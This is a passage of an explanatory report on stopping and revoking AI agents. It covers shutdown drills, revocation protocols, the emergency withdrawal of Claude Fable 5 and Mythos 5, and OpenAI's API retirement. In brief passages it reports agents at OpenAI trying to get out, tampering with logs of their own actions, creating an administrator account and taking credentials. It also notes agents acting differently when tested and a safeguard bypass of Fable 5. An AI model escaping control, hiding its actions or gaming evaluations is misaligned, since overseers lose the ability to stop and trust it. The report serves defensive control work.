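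The online shop could run such a drill with a test inbox and a test payment account. It would start a refund, let the refund agent hand a photograph to its helper, and order both to stop. Staff would then check whether each credential still works and whether any programs are still running. They would also have to wait for the next fifteen-minute timer and the nightly batch, because a five-minute drill would miss both.

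The shop needs staff time and test versions of every connected service to run the drill, and it should repeat the drill whenever the agent gains a tool. Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A drill at OpenAI on 6 July might have gone well, because the known routes out were closed and the first attempts to get out had failed. A capable agent may also recognise a test and behave differently, as Lu warns about evaluations generally.

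### Stopping things in the right order

Lu proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for work that agents have delegated, scheduled or left running. It depends on records of everything each agent starts and the permissions it uses, and these records must be kept where the agents cannot change them.

1. A shutdown controller looks up all work connected with the agent.
2. It disables anything that would start because the agent stopped.
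3. It stops the agent, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
4. A separate verifier looks for programs still running, tasks still waiting and access that still works.
5. People decide whether to restart, after checking the configuration and any saved instructions or data that the agents would use again.

The second step is for cases where stopping an agent triggers more activity. Suppose the refund agent sends a signal every minute, and a developer, wanting refunds to continue after a crash, has added a backup agent that takes over if the signal stops for five minutes. If an administrator kills the main agent at 10:00 because it is paying fraudulent claims, the backup starts at 10:05 and may well pay them too, so she has to disable the backup first. If refunds must continue, a replacement she trusts, perhaps a clerk, should take over before she stops the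 main agent.

This order takes extra time when little is available. Lu says verification should follow an urgent stop and never delay it, but the controller can disable a backup quickly only if someone has recorded that it exists. An agent could also have set up such a task itself.

Keeping the records takes continuing work, and every connected service has to support cancellation and revocation. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure it stops the right agents. The records also need protection. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents at OpenAI had run a large project to tamper with logs of their own actions, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors ultimately see.

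Lu's verifier can confirm only the conditions it checks, so it does not formally prove that all delegated work has ended. A shutdown also cannot reverse what agents have already done in someone else's systems. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent on the evening of 11 July, Hugging Face would still have had to replace the credentials the agents had taken that day.

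## Proving that delegated work has stopped

Lu's verifier cannot formally prove that an authority can cause no new action once its owner has withdrawn it. Zhu and Wang (2026) look for such a proof in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, and they call this state "quiescence". In the shop, that authority is the permission to pay refunds, and the proof would have to cover the photo agent, the payment provider and every message between them.

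### A shutdown that only looks complete

Zhu and Wang begin with a case in which everything the operator can see suggests that the work has stopped. In the shop, the equivalent might begin at 9:55, when the refund agent reserves 180 euros with the payment provider and queues a message asking the photo agent to check a picture and release the money if the damage is real. At 10:00 an administrator cancels the run and receives a confirmation. She revokes the refund agent's token and sees that its process has ended. At 10:10 the photo agent reaches the message, accepts the picture and uses its own credential to turn the reservation into a payment.

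The administrator's three observations were correct, but none concerned the queue. The payment is an orphaned effect like those Khan produced inside single frameworks, though in this case no single company could have foreseen it.

| Observation | What it proves | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server acknowledges a cancellation | The server received the request | The server finishes the task anyway |
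| An A2A agent answers a cancellation | The agent received the request and may have tried to stop | The task completes, or its helpers carry on |
| The process has ended | One program is no longer running | Queued messages, timers and other companies' agents act |
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer honours that token | Other tokens derived from it still work; a service completes an order it has already accepted |
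| One service reports that it has no work left | That service is finished | Another service acts |
| Every service reports that it has no work left | Each was finished when it looked | A message that was in transit between two of them arrives |
| All programs are idle and no messages are in transit | No computation is going on | A timer or a stored credential starts new work |

The first two rows come from the protocols' own rules. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools, has an extension for long jobs. The server accepts the job, returns a task number and delivers the result later. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this extension is part of MCP's July 2026 version. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires a server to acknowledge a request to cancel, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be marked as working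 after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed.

The rules also let the client delete all its data about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking the outcome. This saves storage but leaves the harness with no record of a job that may still be running. A developer who wants a reliable stop should keep the task number and continue checking the task's status.

The documentation for two implementations of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents hand tasks to each other, does not guarantee that a cancel command will stop a task. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents an A2A software library, warns that the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the command, says that developers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancelling;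 an agent that sends no updates may still be working.

Zhu and Wang criticise operators who treat the acknowledgement of a cancellation request as proof that the work has stopped. They do not criticise the protocols, which cannot guarantee cancellation because a remote service may already have passed the point at which it can stop.

### Retiring an authority and fencing each service

The protocol gives each grant of authority an epoch, a number that marks all permissions, jobs and messages created under that grant. Suppose the refund agent works under epoch 7 and the shop wants to end that authority at 10:00.

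1. The shop's permission ledger retires epoch 7 and moves on to epoch 8. In the same transaction it freezes a list of the services that the agent's work can reach, and a list of the messages already in transit between them.
2. From then on the ledger issues nothing under epoch 7. The refund agent cannot obtain new permissions, widen its old ones or pass any on to a helper.
3. Each service installs a fence at the point where it would carry out an action, and refuses every later request under epoch 7. The payment provider does this at 10:03.
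4. Each service accounts for every task it holds under epoch 7 and for every message it sent or received.
5. Each service signs a report, and a separate verifier combines the reports into one verdict.

Unlike a rotated key, epoch 8 carries no permissions until somebody makes a new grant.

Retiring the epoch does not stop work already under way. The payment provider still accepts refunds under epoch 7 until it installs the fence at 10:03. The protocol allows it to accept one at 10:02, but the provider must later sign a receipt showing that it accepted the refund before installing the fence. The provider takes the order of events from its own log, so nobody has to compare two companies' clocks.

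The list of messages accounts for work in transit, which separate reports can miss. The shop's server may correctly report that it has nothing left to do just after sending a photograph, and the imaging company that runs the photo agent may correctly report an empty queue just before the photograph arrives. The protocol therefore gives every message an identifier and requires exactly one recorded ending for it: the receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. Comparing the totals sent and received would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

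The final verdict concerns the authority to start new actions, so a shop owner could misread it. For example, refunds may be waiting in the payment provider's nightly batch. If the provider checks permissions again before paying, it can install the fence at that check, and the refunds will not go out. If it pays the batch without another check, Zhu and Wang treat each refund as committed once the provider has accepted it. The verifier may then report quiescence at 10:30 even though the customer will still get her money at midnight. The receipts identify each such refund, so the shop can ask the provider to cancel it.

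### Three verdicts, and why a timeout is not success

The verifier reports "quiescent" only if every fence is in place and the services have accounted for every task and message. It reports "not quiescent" if it has evidence of something live, such as an unfinished photo check. If it knows of nothing live but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, it reports "indeterminate". If one service reports a live task, the verdict is therefore "not quiescent" even when another service does not answer.

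Many systems would have only the first two verdicts and would treat a long silence as success. Suppose the imaging company's server stops responding at 10:05 and still hasn't answered by 11:00. It may have had no work left, or the refund agent's message may be on its disk, and the photo agent will read it when somebody restarts the machine. The shop can't tell which from the silence, even if it waits until noon.

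Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a complete list of its work nor a fence, any verifier that reports success when the service is finished will also report success when it is not. A verifier that never reports success avoids that error, but it also misses the services that have stopped. For a service like this, the evidence supports only a verdict of "indeterminate".

Elapsed time counts as evidence when the service enforces the limit. If the payment provider refuses to pay out any reservation older than 30 minutes, and the shop can rely on the provider's clock, an expired reservation is closed. A time limit in MCP's extension is weaker evidence. When a task's stated lifetime ends, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but neither step shows whether the work took place. Some time limits apply only to the call, not to the work. The data company Redpanda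 sells a tool that sends A2A cancellations. According to Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the tool's timeout option ends the call after a set time. An operator whose call ends this way has no answer to the cancellation request.

Under this strict rule, the shop never gets a positive verdict if the imaging company never comes back, even if the missing server was harmless. The administrator may isolate the server or raise the alarm, but she may not record the shutdown as complete. A shop that depends on one uncooperative supplier would get "indeterminate" after every shutdown, and its staff might learn to ignore it. That verdict is still more useful than a false confirmation, because the verifier's evidence shows which supplier caused it.

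### Seventeen cases and 44 altered records

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a program that contacts no outside service. A separate worker process simulates the remote agent, and each "action" is a harmless entry in a local record.

The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same scheduled action. In both cases that used cancellation alone, the action took place after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. The action also took place in the one case that retired the epoch without a fence. In both cases that retired the epoch and used a fence, the service refused the action. The action was already scheduled each time, so the fence must have made the difference. The fence also worked after a restart, and against a program that had loaded its copy of the permissions before the shutdown.

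All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. In two, the evidence was incomplete and the verdict was correctly "indeterminate". A separately written checking program reached the same result from the records of all 17. Zhu and Wang then altered records in 44 ways and recalculated the checksums so that a broken checksum would not reveal the change. The checker rejected all 44, including one in which a message left its sender after the epoch had ended.

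The numbers are small, and the same two people wrote the protocol, the cases, the checker and the alterations. The tests show that their program does what they intended. The stronger claim, that the verifier never wrongly reports quiescence, rests on mathematical proofs that hold only under a list of assumptions.

The proof assumes that the agent may create helpers just before the shutdown, reuse old credentials or race to finish an action, so the protocol does not depend on the agent's obedience. But the proof also assumes that the agent cannot act through a service that is missing from the register. An administrator account that an agent had created for itself, as happened at OpenAI, could allow this, and the proof would not cover that case.

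An unregistered route is therefore more dangerous than a registered service that does not answer, because the verdict stays "quiescent" even if work delegated through that route is still running. When a registered service does not answer, the verdict is "indeterminate", which someone can investigate.

Like Lu's shutdown, the protocol does not reverse past actions, and recovering a fraudulent refund is a new task that needs its own permission.

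Zhu and Wang do not claim that their protocol has been deployed. To use it with an MCP server, a company would need the final status of each task, a list of the work that the server has passed on, and a fence that can block actions at the point where they take effect. MCP's extension provides a status query but no command for the list or the fence, so someone would have to build both for each server.

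### An agent with two owners

Suppose the imaging company lets an insurer, as well as the shop, use its photo agent. The insurer's claims agent sends it pictures of damaged parcels, and the shop's refund agent sends it pictures of damaged goods. The refund agent also uses a delivery company's pick-up agent, which sends drivers to collect returns. The shop now withdraws the refund agent's authority. Which agents should stop?

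Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer with a formula. Draw each agent as a point and each delegation as an arrow from the party that grants authority to the one that receives it. Call the whole drawing *G*, and the arrow that the owner removes *e*. Then reach(*G*) is the set of all parties that can be reached by following arrows from an original owner, here the shop or the insurer. The agents that should stop are

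reach(*G*) minus reach(*G* without *e*).

In the example, *e* is the arrow from the shop to the refund agent. Before *e* is removed, reach(*G*) contains the two owners and all four agents. Afterwards it contains only the two owners, the claims agent and the photo agent, so the refund agent and the pick-up agent should stop.

| Agent | Who runs it | Under the formula | If the shop revokes the whole subtree | If the shop revokes only within its own systems |
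|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Shop | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Pick-up agent | Delivery company | Stops | Stops | Continues, wrongly |
| Photo agent | Imaging company | Continues for the insurer | Stops, wrongly | Continues |
| Claims agent | Insurer | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The subtree is everything below the refund agent, including the photo agent. Revoking all of it would leave the insurer without photo checks because of a decision by a shop it may not know. Revoking only within the shop's own systems spares the photo agent, but the pick-up agent keeps sending drivers to collect returns for an agent that no longer exists. Liu and colleagues point out that common tools, including OAuth token revocation, also work within one administrative area.

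A company that withdraws several delegations at once can misapply the formula. Suppose the shop and the insurer both cancel on the same day, and the software calculates each effect separately from the original drawing. In each calculation the photo agent still has the other customer, so the software doesn't stop it, and it keeps running with no owner. The software has to remove both arrows before it calculates. Liu and colleagues simulated 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals on random graphs, and adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of them. Random graphs do not show how often this happens in business, but security staff are especially likely to revoke many delegations at once during an emergency.

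The formula applies only when one owner's consent is enough. If the photo agent needed consent from both the shop and the insurer, it would have to stop as soon as either withdrew it. Liu and colleagues accept that such arrangements need a different formula.

It also identifies agents but doesn't determine what happens to their unfinished jobs. The photo agent may go on working for the insurer, but the shop's pictures are still in its queue. Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which authority each job uses. A job that uses the shop's retired authority has to end, unless it can switch, in one recorded step, to another current authority that covers exactly the same job. Without this rule, the photo agent could finish the shop's work under the insurer's permission, which they call "root laundering". The insurer never agreed to pay the shop's refunds, so this job can't switch to the insurer's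 authority and has to end.

### Checking the calculation without a central register

The companies in the example have no common administrator, and the insurer has no reason to take the shop's word about who should stop. Under *VERA*, each party signs the delegations it grants, and each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. If someone tried to shut down the photo agent by presenting the shop's withdrawn delegation and leaving out the insurer's valid one, the imaging company's signed list would reveal the omission.

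Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan examined. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. The formula left that agent running in all 320, while revoking the subtree always stopped it. Revoking within one area missed at least one agent in each of the 880 withdrawals that should have stopped an agent in another company's area.

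These results largely follow from the definitions. The tests also show that existing frameworks can record enough information to do the calculation, and that the calculation is quick. It took about two milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, though checking the signatures took almost half a second. The 500 runs are 20 repetitions of each of 25 combinations of workflow and input, which the researchers designed themselves.

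To see how often sharing occurs in other people's software, they also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 independent LangGraph applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had more than one predecessor. This suggests that sharing is common in the structure of such programs, but a workflow step is not necessarily an agent with its own authority.

### What tool gateways have to confirm

*VERA* determines who should stop but relies on other systems to deliver the order. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which shares two authors with *VERA*, examines delivery at tool gateways, the checkpoints that pass an agent's calls on to its tools. A gateway often keeps its own copy of the agent's permissions so that it can decide quickly. After a revocation, that copy is out of date until it is updated.

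They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has put the message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked the message and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during the observation period |

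An operator may call the revocation complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. She must name the gateways, the calls to watch and the observation period in advance, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient gateway from the list afterwards. Each receipt must identify the gateway, the delegation and the revocation, and state when the refusal took effect. For C5 she needs evidence from the tools themselves, such as the files or the database, because a gateway's report that it refused a call does not independently show that nothing changed. A forbidden action that gets through is still a violation, even if a receipt arrives later.

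The main experiment shows why a stored revocation is not enough to prove that work has stopped. Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on rented cloud servers, with two receivers that each passed revocations to four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver accepted, stored and confirmed the revocation, but its four gateways did not receive it. Of 225 calls under the revoked permission, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and again on a second set of servers. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways rejected all 225 calls.

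The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four gateways they cut off, so that figure does not estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment showed that a login system can have confirmation of delivery while half of an agent's calls still succeed. In a related test, the sending system had marked the acknowledged message as delivered and no longer held it for another attempt.

A live agent behaved less predictably. Liu and colleagues gave an existing test agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, ten tasks with files and databases and revoked its permission after its first call. When the gateways had installed the refusal, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When the refusal had not reached the gateways, it made 344 further calls and changed something 145 times. Some of these runs still did no harm, because the agent stopped by itself or only read data. The agent solved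 its task in only 4 of 60 runs, so the results may not apply to more capable agents.

The researchers also tested how often simpler rules would mislead an operator. Only one of their eight test situations was a complete revocation. A rule that counted a stored message as completion was wrong in seven. A rule that waited for a receipt from every gateway was wrong in five, for example because an action had already got through or the observation period was not over. The full set of conditions gave the right answer in all eight, though the researchers had designed both the situations and the conditions.

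C5 is weaker than quiescence in one respect, because it covers only the chosen calls and period. It would not cover an action an hour after that period, whereas a working fence blocks every later action under the retired epoch. But quiescence depends on each service's signed statement that its fence works, and looking for forbidden actions afterwards is a way to test that statement. A shop with enough leverage over its payment provider would want both a signed confirmation that the fence is in place and a check of the next morning's payments.

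Storing receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds on the researchers' test machine, and they consider their design too slow for production without changes. Their tests used invented identities and no live business systems.

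## Withdrawing a model within hours: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Liu and colleagues had to deliver each revocation to eight gateways. A company that hosts a model can instead refuse all calls to it at its own interface, which cuts off every agent that depends on the model at about the same time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5.

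Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

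### Four hours and 38 minutes

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) timed the end of his own access with a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The other times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and two notices collected by IsDown, a site that tracks outages, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notices appear to use UTC, which is four hours ahead of Eastern Time.

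| 12 June, Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page reports that it has suspended access |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
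| 9:57 pm | Willison's last successful call |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's next call fails |

Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the order. Other customers may have lost it a little earlier or later; Axios reports that access ended at about 10 pm. The technical work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic's leaders were still arguing with the administration after they learned of the export rules.

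Fable 5 also kept answering for more than an hour after the status page reported the suspension. If the online shop's refund agent had used Fable 5, its runs at 9:00, 9:15, 9:30 and 9:45 would probably all have worked. A customer who needs to know when a model stopped should therefore test it, as Willison did.

### What an agent received

Willison's failed call returned a 404 ("not found") error with a message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. The interface did not switch him to it. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed while new requests "quietly fell back" to Opus 4.8. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic's apps made the switch and developers who called the model directly got the error. In that case, whether a new request failed or went to Opus 4.8 depended on the harness.

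| What the harness does with the error | What happens to the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Stops and alerts staff | Customers' requests wait in the inbox |
| Tries again | The calls keep failing, for 19 days if nobody intervenes |
| Switches to another model | Refunds continue, with a different model deciding who gets them |

Many harnesses retry failed requests because that is a sensible default for a brief outage. When a 404 error names a replacement model, however, a person has to step in or the harness has to switch to an alternative prepared in advance.

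A run that loses its model partway through is harder to repair. Suppose the model decides on a refund at 9:58 and the harness sends the payment order. A minute later, the harness calls the model to write to the customer, but the call fails. The customer gets her money but no message, and her request may still look unanswered. If staff restart the job the next day without checking the payment records, the agent could pay her twice.

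Anthropic's refusal did not affect the refund agent's timer, payment key or queued refunds. An agent that switched to Opus 4.8 kept every permission it had under Fable 5. Withdrawing a model can therefore keep people from using its capabilities, which was the government's aim, but it does not reliably stop an agent that misuses its access.

The replacement can also do worse work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's own figures as reported by Claude Marketplaces. The difference would hardly matter for an agent that handles refunds, but it might for a team halfway through rewriting a large program. Opus 4.8 also had 12 minutes of raised error rates that night, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The notice gives no cause, so the errors may have had nothing to do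 with the suspension, but a provider that sends everyone to the same substitute risks overloading it.

Sometimes the platform chooses the substitute. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, has a default model that users cannot fully disable. According to a reply in a July thread on its forum, *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*, Cursor switches to this default whenever the selected model is unavailable. Work can continue, but a company that has approved only certain models may find that its code has gone to one it hasn't approved.

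### Resellers and platforms

Many customers bought Fable 5 through resellers rather than from Anthropic. AWS, which offered it through its cloud, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day. Switching resellers would not have restored access, because they all withdrew the model.

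Some users heard about the withdrawal late. Netlify, a web hosting company, relays its customers' calls to AI models. Pingoru's copy of Netlify's incident notice, *AI Gateway* (2026), shows that Netlify reported failing Fable 5 requests almost six and a half hours after Willison lost access. Netlify marked the incident "resolved" on 15 June, 16 days before Fable 5 returned. It may have meant only that it had nothing left to fix, but if a shop had restarted its agent because of that label, the agent's requests would still have failed.

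Few accounts describe what individual businesses did that weekend. The research firm Gartner considers the immediate impact limited, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days. GitHub had also left Fable 5 off by default for Copilot's business customers. However, an agent set to always use the newest model could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to switch it.

Most of the advice that followed was about finding such connections. Greenberg Traurig told companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallbacks, including those inside sales platforms and coding tools from other suppliers. It also recommended recording when access ended and which model took over, and checking whether contracts, data rules or internal policies required a review before the switch. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, adds that companies should test a fallback before they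 need it and list every workflow that has a specific model's name written into its code.

Data rules can make a fallback unsafe in one direction only. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for misuse, whereas under an arrangement with GitHub it kept none for the other Claude models in Copilot. A company that promises its clients that no supplier stores their data can fall back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but its harness must never fall back from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

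### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Under US export law, providing a controlled product to a foreigner abroad is an export and requires a licence. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving access to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To keep the models available, Anthropic would have needed licences for all the foreign nationals who used them.

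Anthropic also had to know who its users were, but the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Each call to a model carries a key that identifies the customer's account, and an internet address suggests roughly where the computer is, but neither establishes the user's nationality. A German programmer may live in Texas, for example.

Agents make this harder because one key may serve many people. The refund agent calls the model on a timer for a shop whose clerks and developers may be of several nationalities. Greenberg Traurig warns that the controls could cover such indirect use by foreign employees or contractors, including through autonomous agents. Even proof that a customer was an American company would not have shown whether foreign nationals were using the model through it, which was what mattered under the order.

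Anthropic could keep Opus 4.8 available because each call names the model to be used. Similarly, Microsoft can let an administrator stop one group of agents because each agent's identity is tied to a blueprint. A provider can stop part of its service only if it already records the attribute that separates that part from the rest. Anthropic had only a few hours' notice. With a few weeks, it might have collected proof of nationality, though many users would have objected to showing the company a passport.

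### The government's case and Anthropic's objections

The order cited national security. According to Anthropic, it followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Axios writes that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. An administration official said no other company's model reached the level of Mythos, and the government wanted to be sure its national security systems were prepared before anyone released a model at that level.

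Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave a similar account. According to The State of AI's summary, he said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or take it down, and Amodei declined.

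Anthropic disputed the evidence, saying on 12 June that the government had described only one possible bypass, and only verbally, and that the vulnerabilities involved were minor and already known. Anthropic reports that it later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the Amazon report. Anthropic had given her the report, but she had more information than most outside commentators.

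Anthropic objected that the government acted without a transparent procedure grounded in technical facts. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that provides such a procedure. It also argued that the government was withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow bypass, and that applying this standard generally would halt almost all new releases.

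The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before it got the 90-minute deadline. Both sources are anonymous, and their accounts are hard to reconcile.

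The published evidence favors Anthropic's argument about the size of the danger, since withdrawing one model does little good if eight others can do the same thing. However, most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known more than it published. The officials' complaint that Anthropic refused to pause is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could not have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, so taking the model down was the only quick precaution available, and the company chose not to do so voluntarily.

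### A return in stages

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. The short list of known partners probably made this easier, although US organisations also employ foreign nationals and Anthropic does not explain how it dealt with them. On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies were satisfied with Fable 5 but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed.

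The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own apps and its developer API, and said that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry would follow as quickly as possible. GitHub announced the same day, in a post copied by TraeAI, that Fable 5 was available again in Copilot. For the first week, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

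Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his side had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also says a testing centre within the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

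The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When this happens, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A coding agent that had worked well on Fable 5 in June could do parts of the same task on a weaker model in July, even though the model name had not changed. Its owner should test it again before relying on it. If she had changed its settings to use Opus 4.8, she had to change them back herself.

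Along with the repair, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft measures severity by how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it.

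An agreed scale might have narrowed the June dispute, because officials and Anthropic had no common standard for when a bypass justifies a shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first question. But Anthropic proposed the scale afterward, and the government has good reason to want a say in setting the thresholds.

### When the weights are public

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because its weights stayed on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download them and run the model. An order to such a developer could stop new downloads from its website and shut down any service it hosts, but a refund agent that used a copy on the shop's own server would keep working.

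According to The State of AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax took the opportunity to promote its M3 model as one that nobody could switch off centrally. Forrester advises businesses to keep exploring models they can run themselves, and to consider providers in other regions as a backup. Running a model locally takes hardware and skilled staff. A shop that rents a published model from a hosting company avoids that expense, but the host can still refuse service. The shop could then move the same model to another host, which Fable 5's customers could not do.

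The same independence makes a dangerous model very hard to recall or repair. Every request to Fable 5 passes through Anthropic's safeguards, so one new classifier covered all its users. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but people with the old copy can keep running it, without any classifier. To stop a harmful agent built on such a copy, someone has to reach the machine it runs on or the services that still accept its credentials.

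## Replacing a model or interface on a schedule

Providers usually announce a shutdown date months ahead, though Anthropic's customers had no warning before their agents lost access to Fable 5. Advance notice gives the people who run an agent time to find everything that depends on the retiring product and to test a successor. They also have to move the old agent's unfinished work and revoke its access.

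### OpenAI's Assistants API

Outside developers built agents on OpenAI's Assistants API, which kept much of each agent on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, an "assistant" stored the choice of model, the instructions and the list of tools. A "thread" stored the messages of one conversation, and a "run" processed a thread in the background. If the online shop had built its refund agent this way, it would have depended on OpenAI for the model, part of the harness and much of the memory.

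When OpenAI (2025) announced the shutdown, it described assistants as an "early take on how agents could be built" and told developers that the replacement, the Responses API, now had the same features. Most of the dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retirements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI releases the Responses API and plans to end the Assistants API in 2026 |
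| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI gives developers one year's notice |
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of reusable prompts, its suggested replacement for stored assistants |
| 26 August 2026 | The Assistants API shuts down |
| 30 November 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of reusable prompts |

The replacement had the same features, but developers still had to move their agents to it. A button in OpenAI's dashboard turned an assistant's instructions and tools into a reusable prompt. OpenAI then scheduled those prompts for shutdown too, so a developer who followed the recommended route had to move the instructions again, into the application's own code, within 15 months of the first notice.

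Stored conversations were harder to move. In June 2026 OpenAI was still telling developers that it would not provide an automated tool to migrate them. It published a sample program that copied each thread's messages into the new system, but the program worked only while the old interface was running. Developers can now carry over only the messages their own application had saved.

Under the new system, developers' own code also manages the loop of tool calls, retries failed requests and trims long conversations, which OpenAI used to do for them. This gives developers more control over how a run stops, but they also have to make sure that cancelling it works. Khan found that several established frameworks do not cancel runs reliably.

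The API closed on the announced day, and OpenAI now lists it as "no longer available". Some end users lost their agents sooner. OpenWidget, which supplies tools for websites, had built an AI assistant on the API and decided not to support the replacement. OpenWidget announced in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) that it would switch the assistant off on 25 August, a day before the API closed, and that the chat history would then become inaccessible. It last updated this notice on 19 August. OpenWidget may have warned customers earlier by other means, but anyone who relied on the notice had six days to prepare, while OpenWidget had had a year.

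### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. For preview models, it may give as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it, and then promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible.

In 2026 OpenAI mostly kept to these periods. On 11 June it announced that it would retire the original GPT-5 on 11 December, giving six months' notice. Customers of a preview model for operating a computer got three months' notice, far more than the minimum. The promise covers only models, but an agent may depend on other products too. OpenAI gave 180 days' notice for Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, slightly less than a generally available model would get.

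TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled by a website for system administrators, shows how the other large providers set retirement dates. Anthropic publishes "not sooner than" dates for some models before deciding when to retire them. These dates help with planning, but a customer cannot tell from them whether a model has one more month or another year. Google describes all the dates on its list as the earliest possible.

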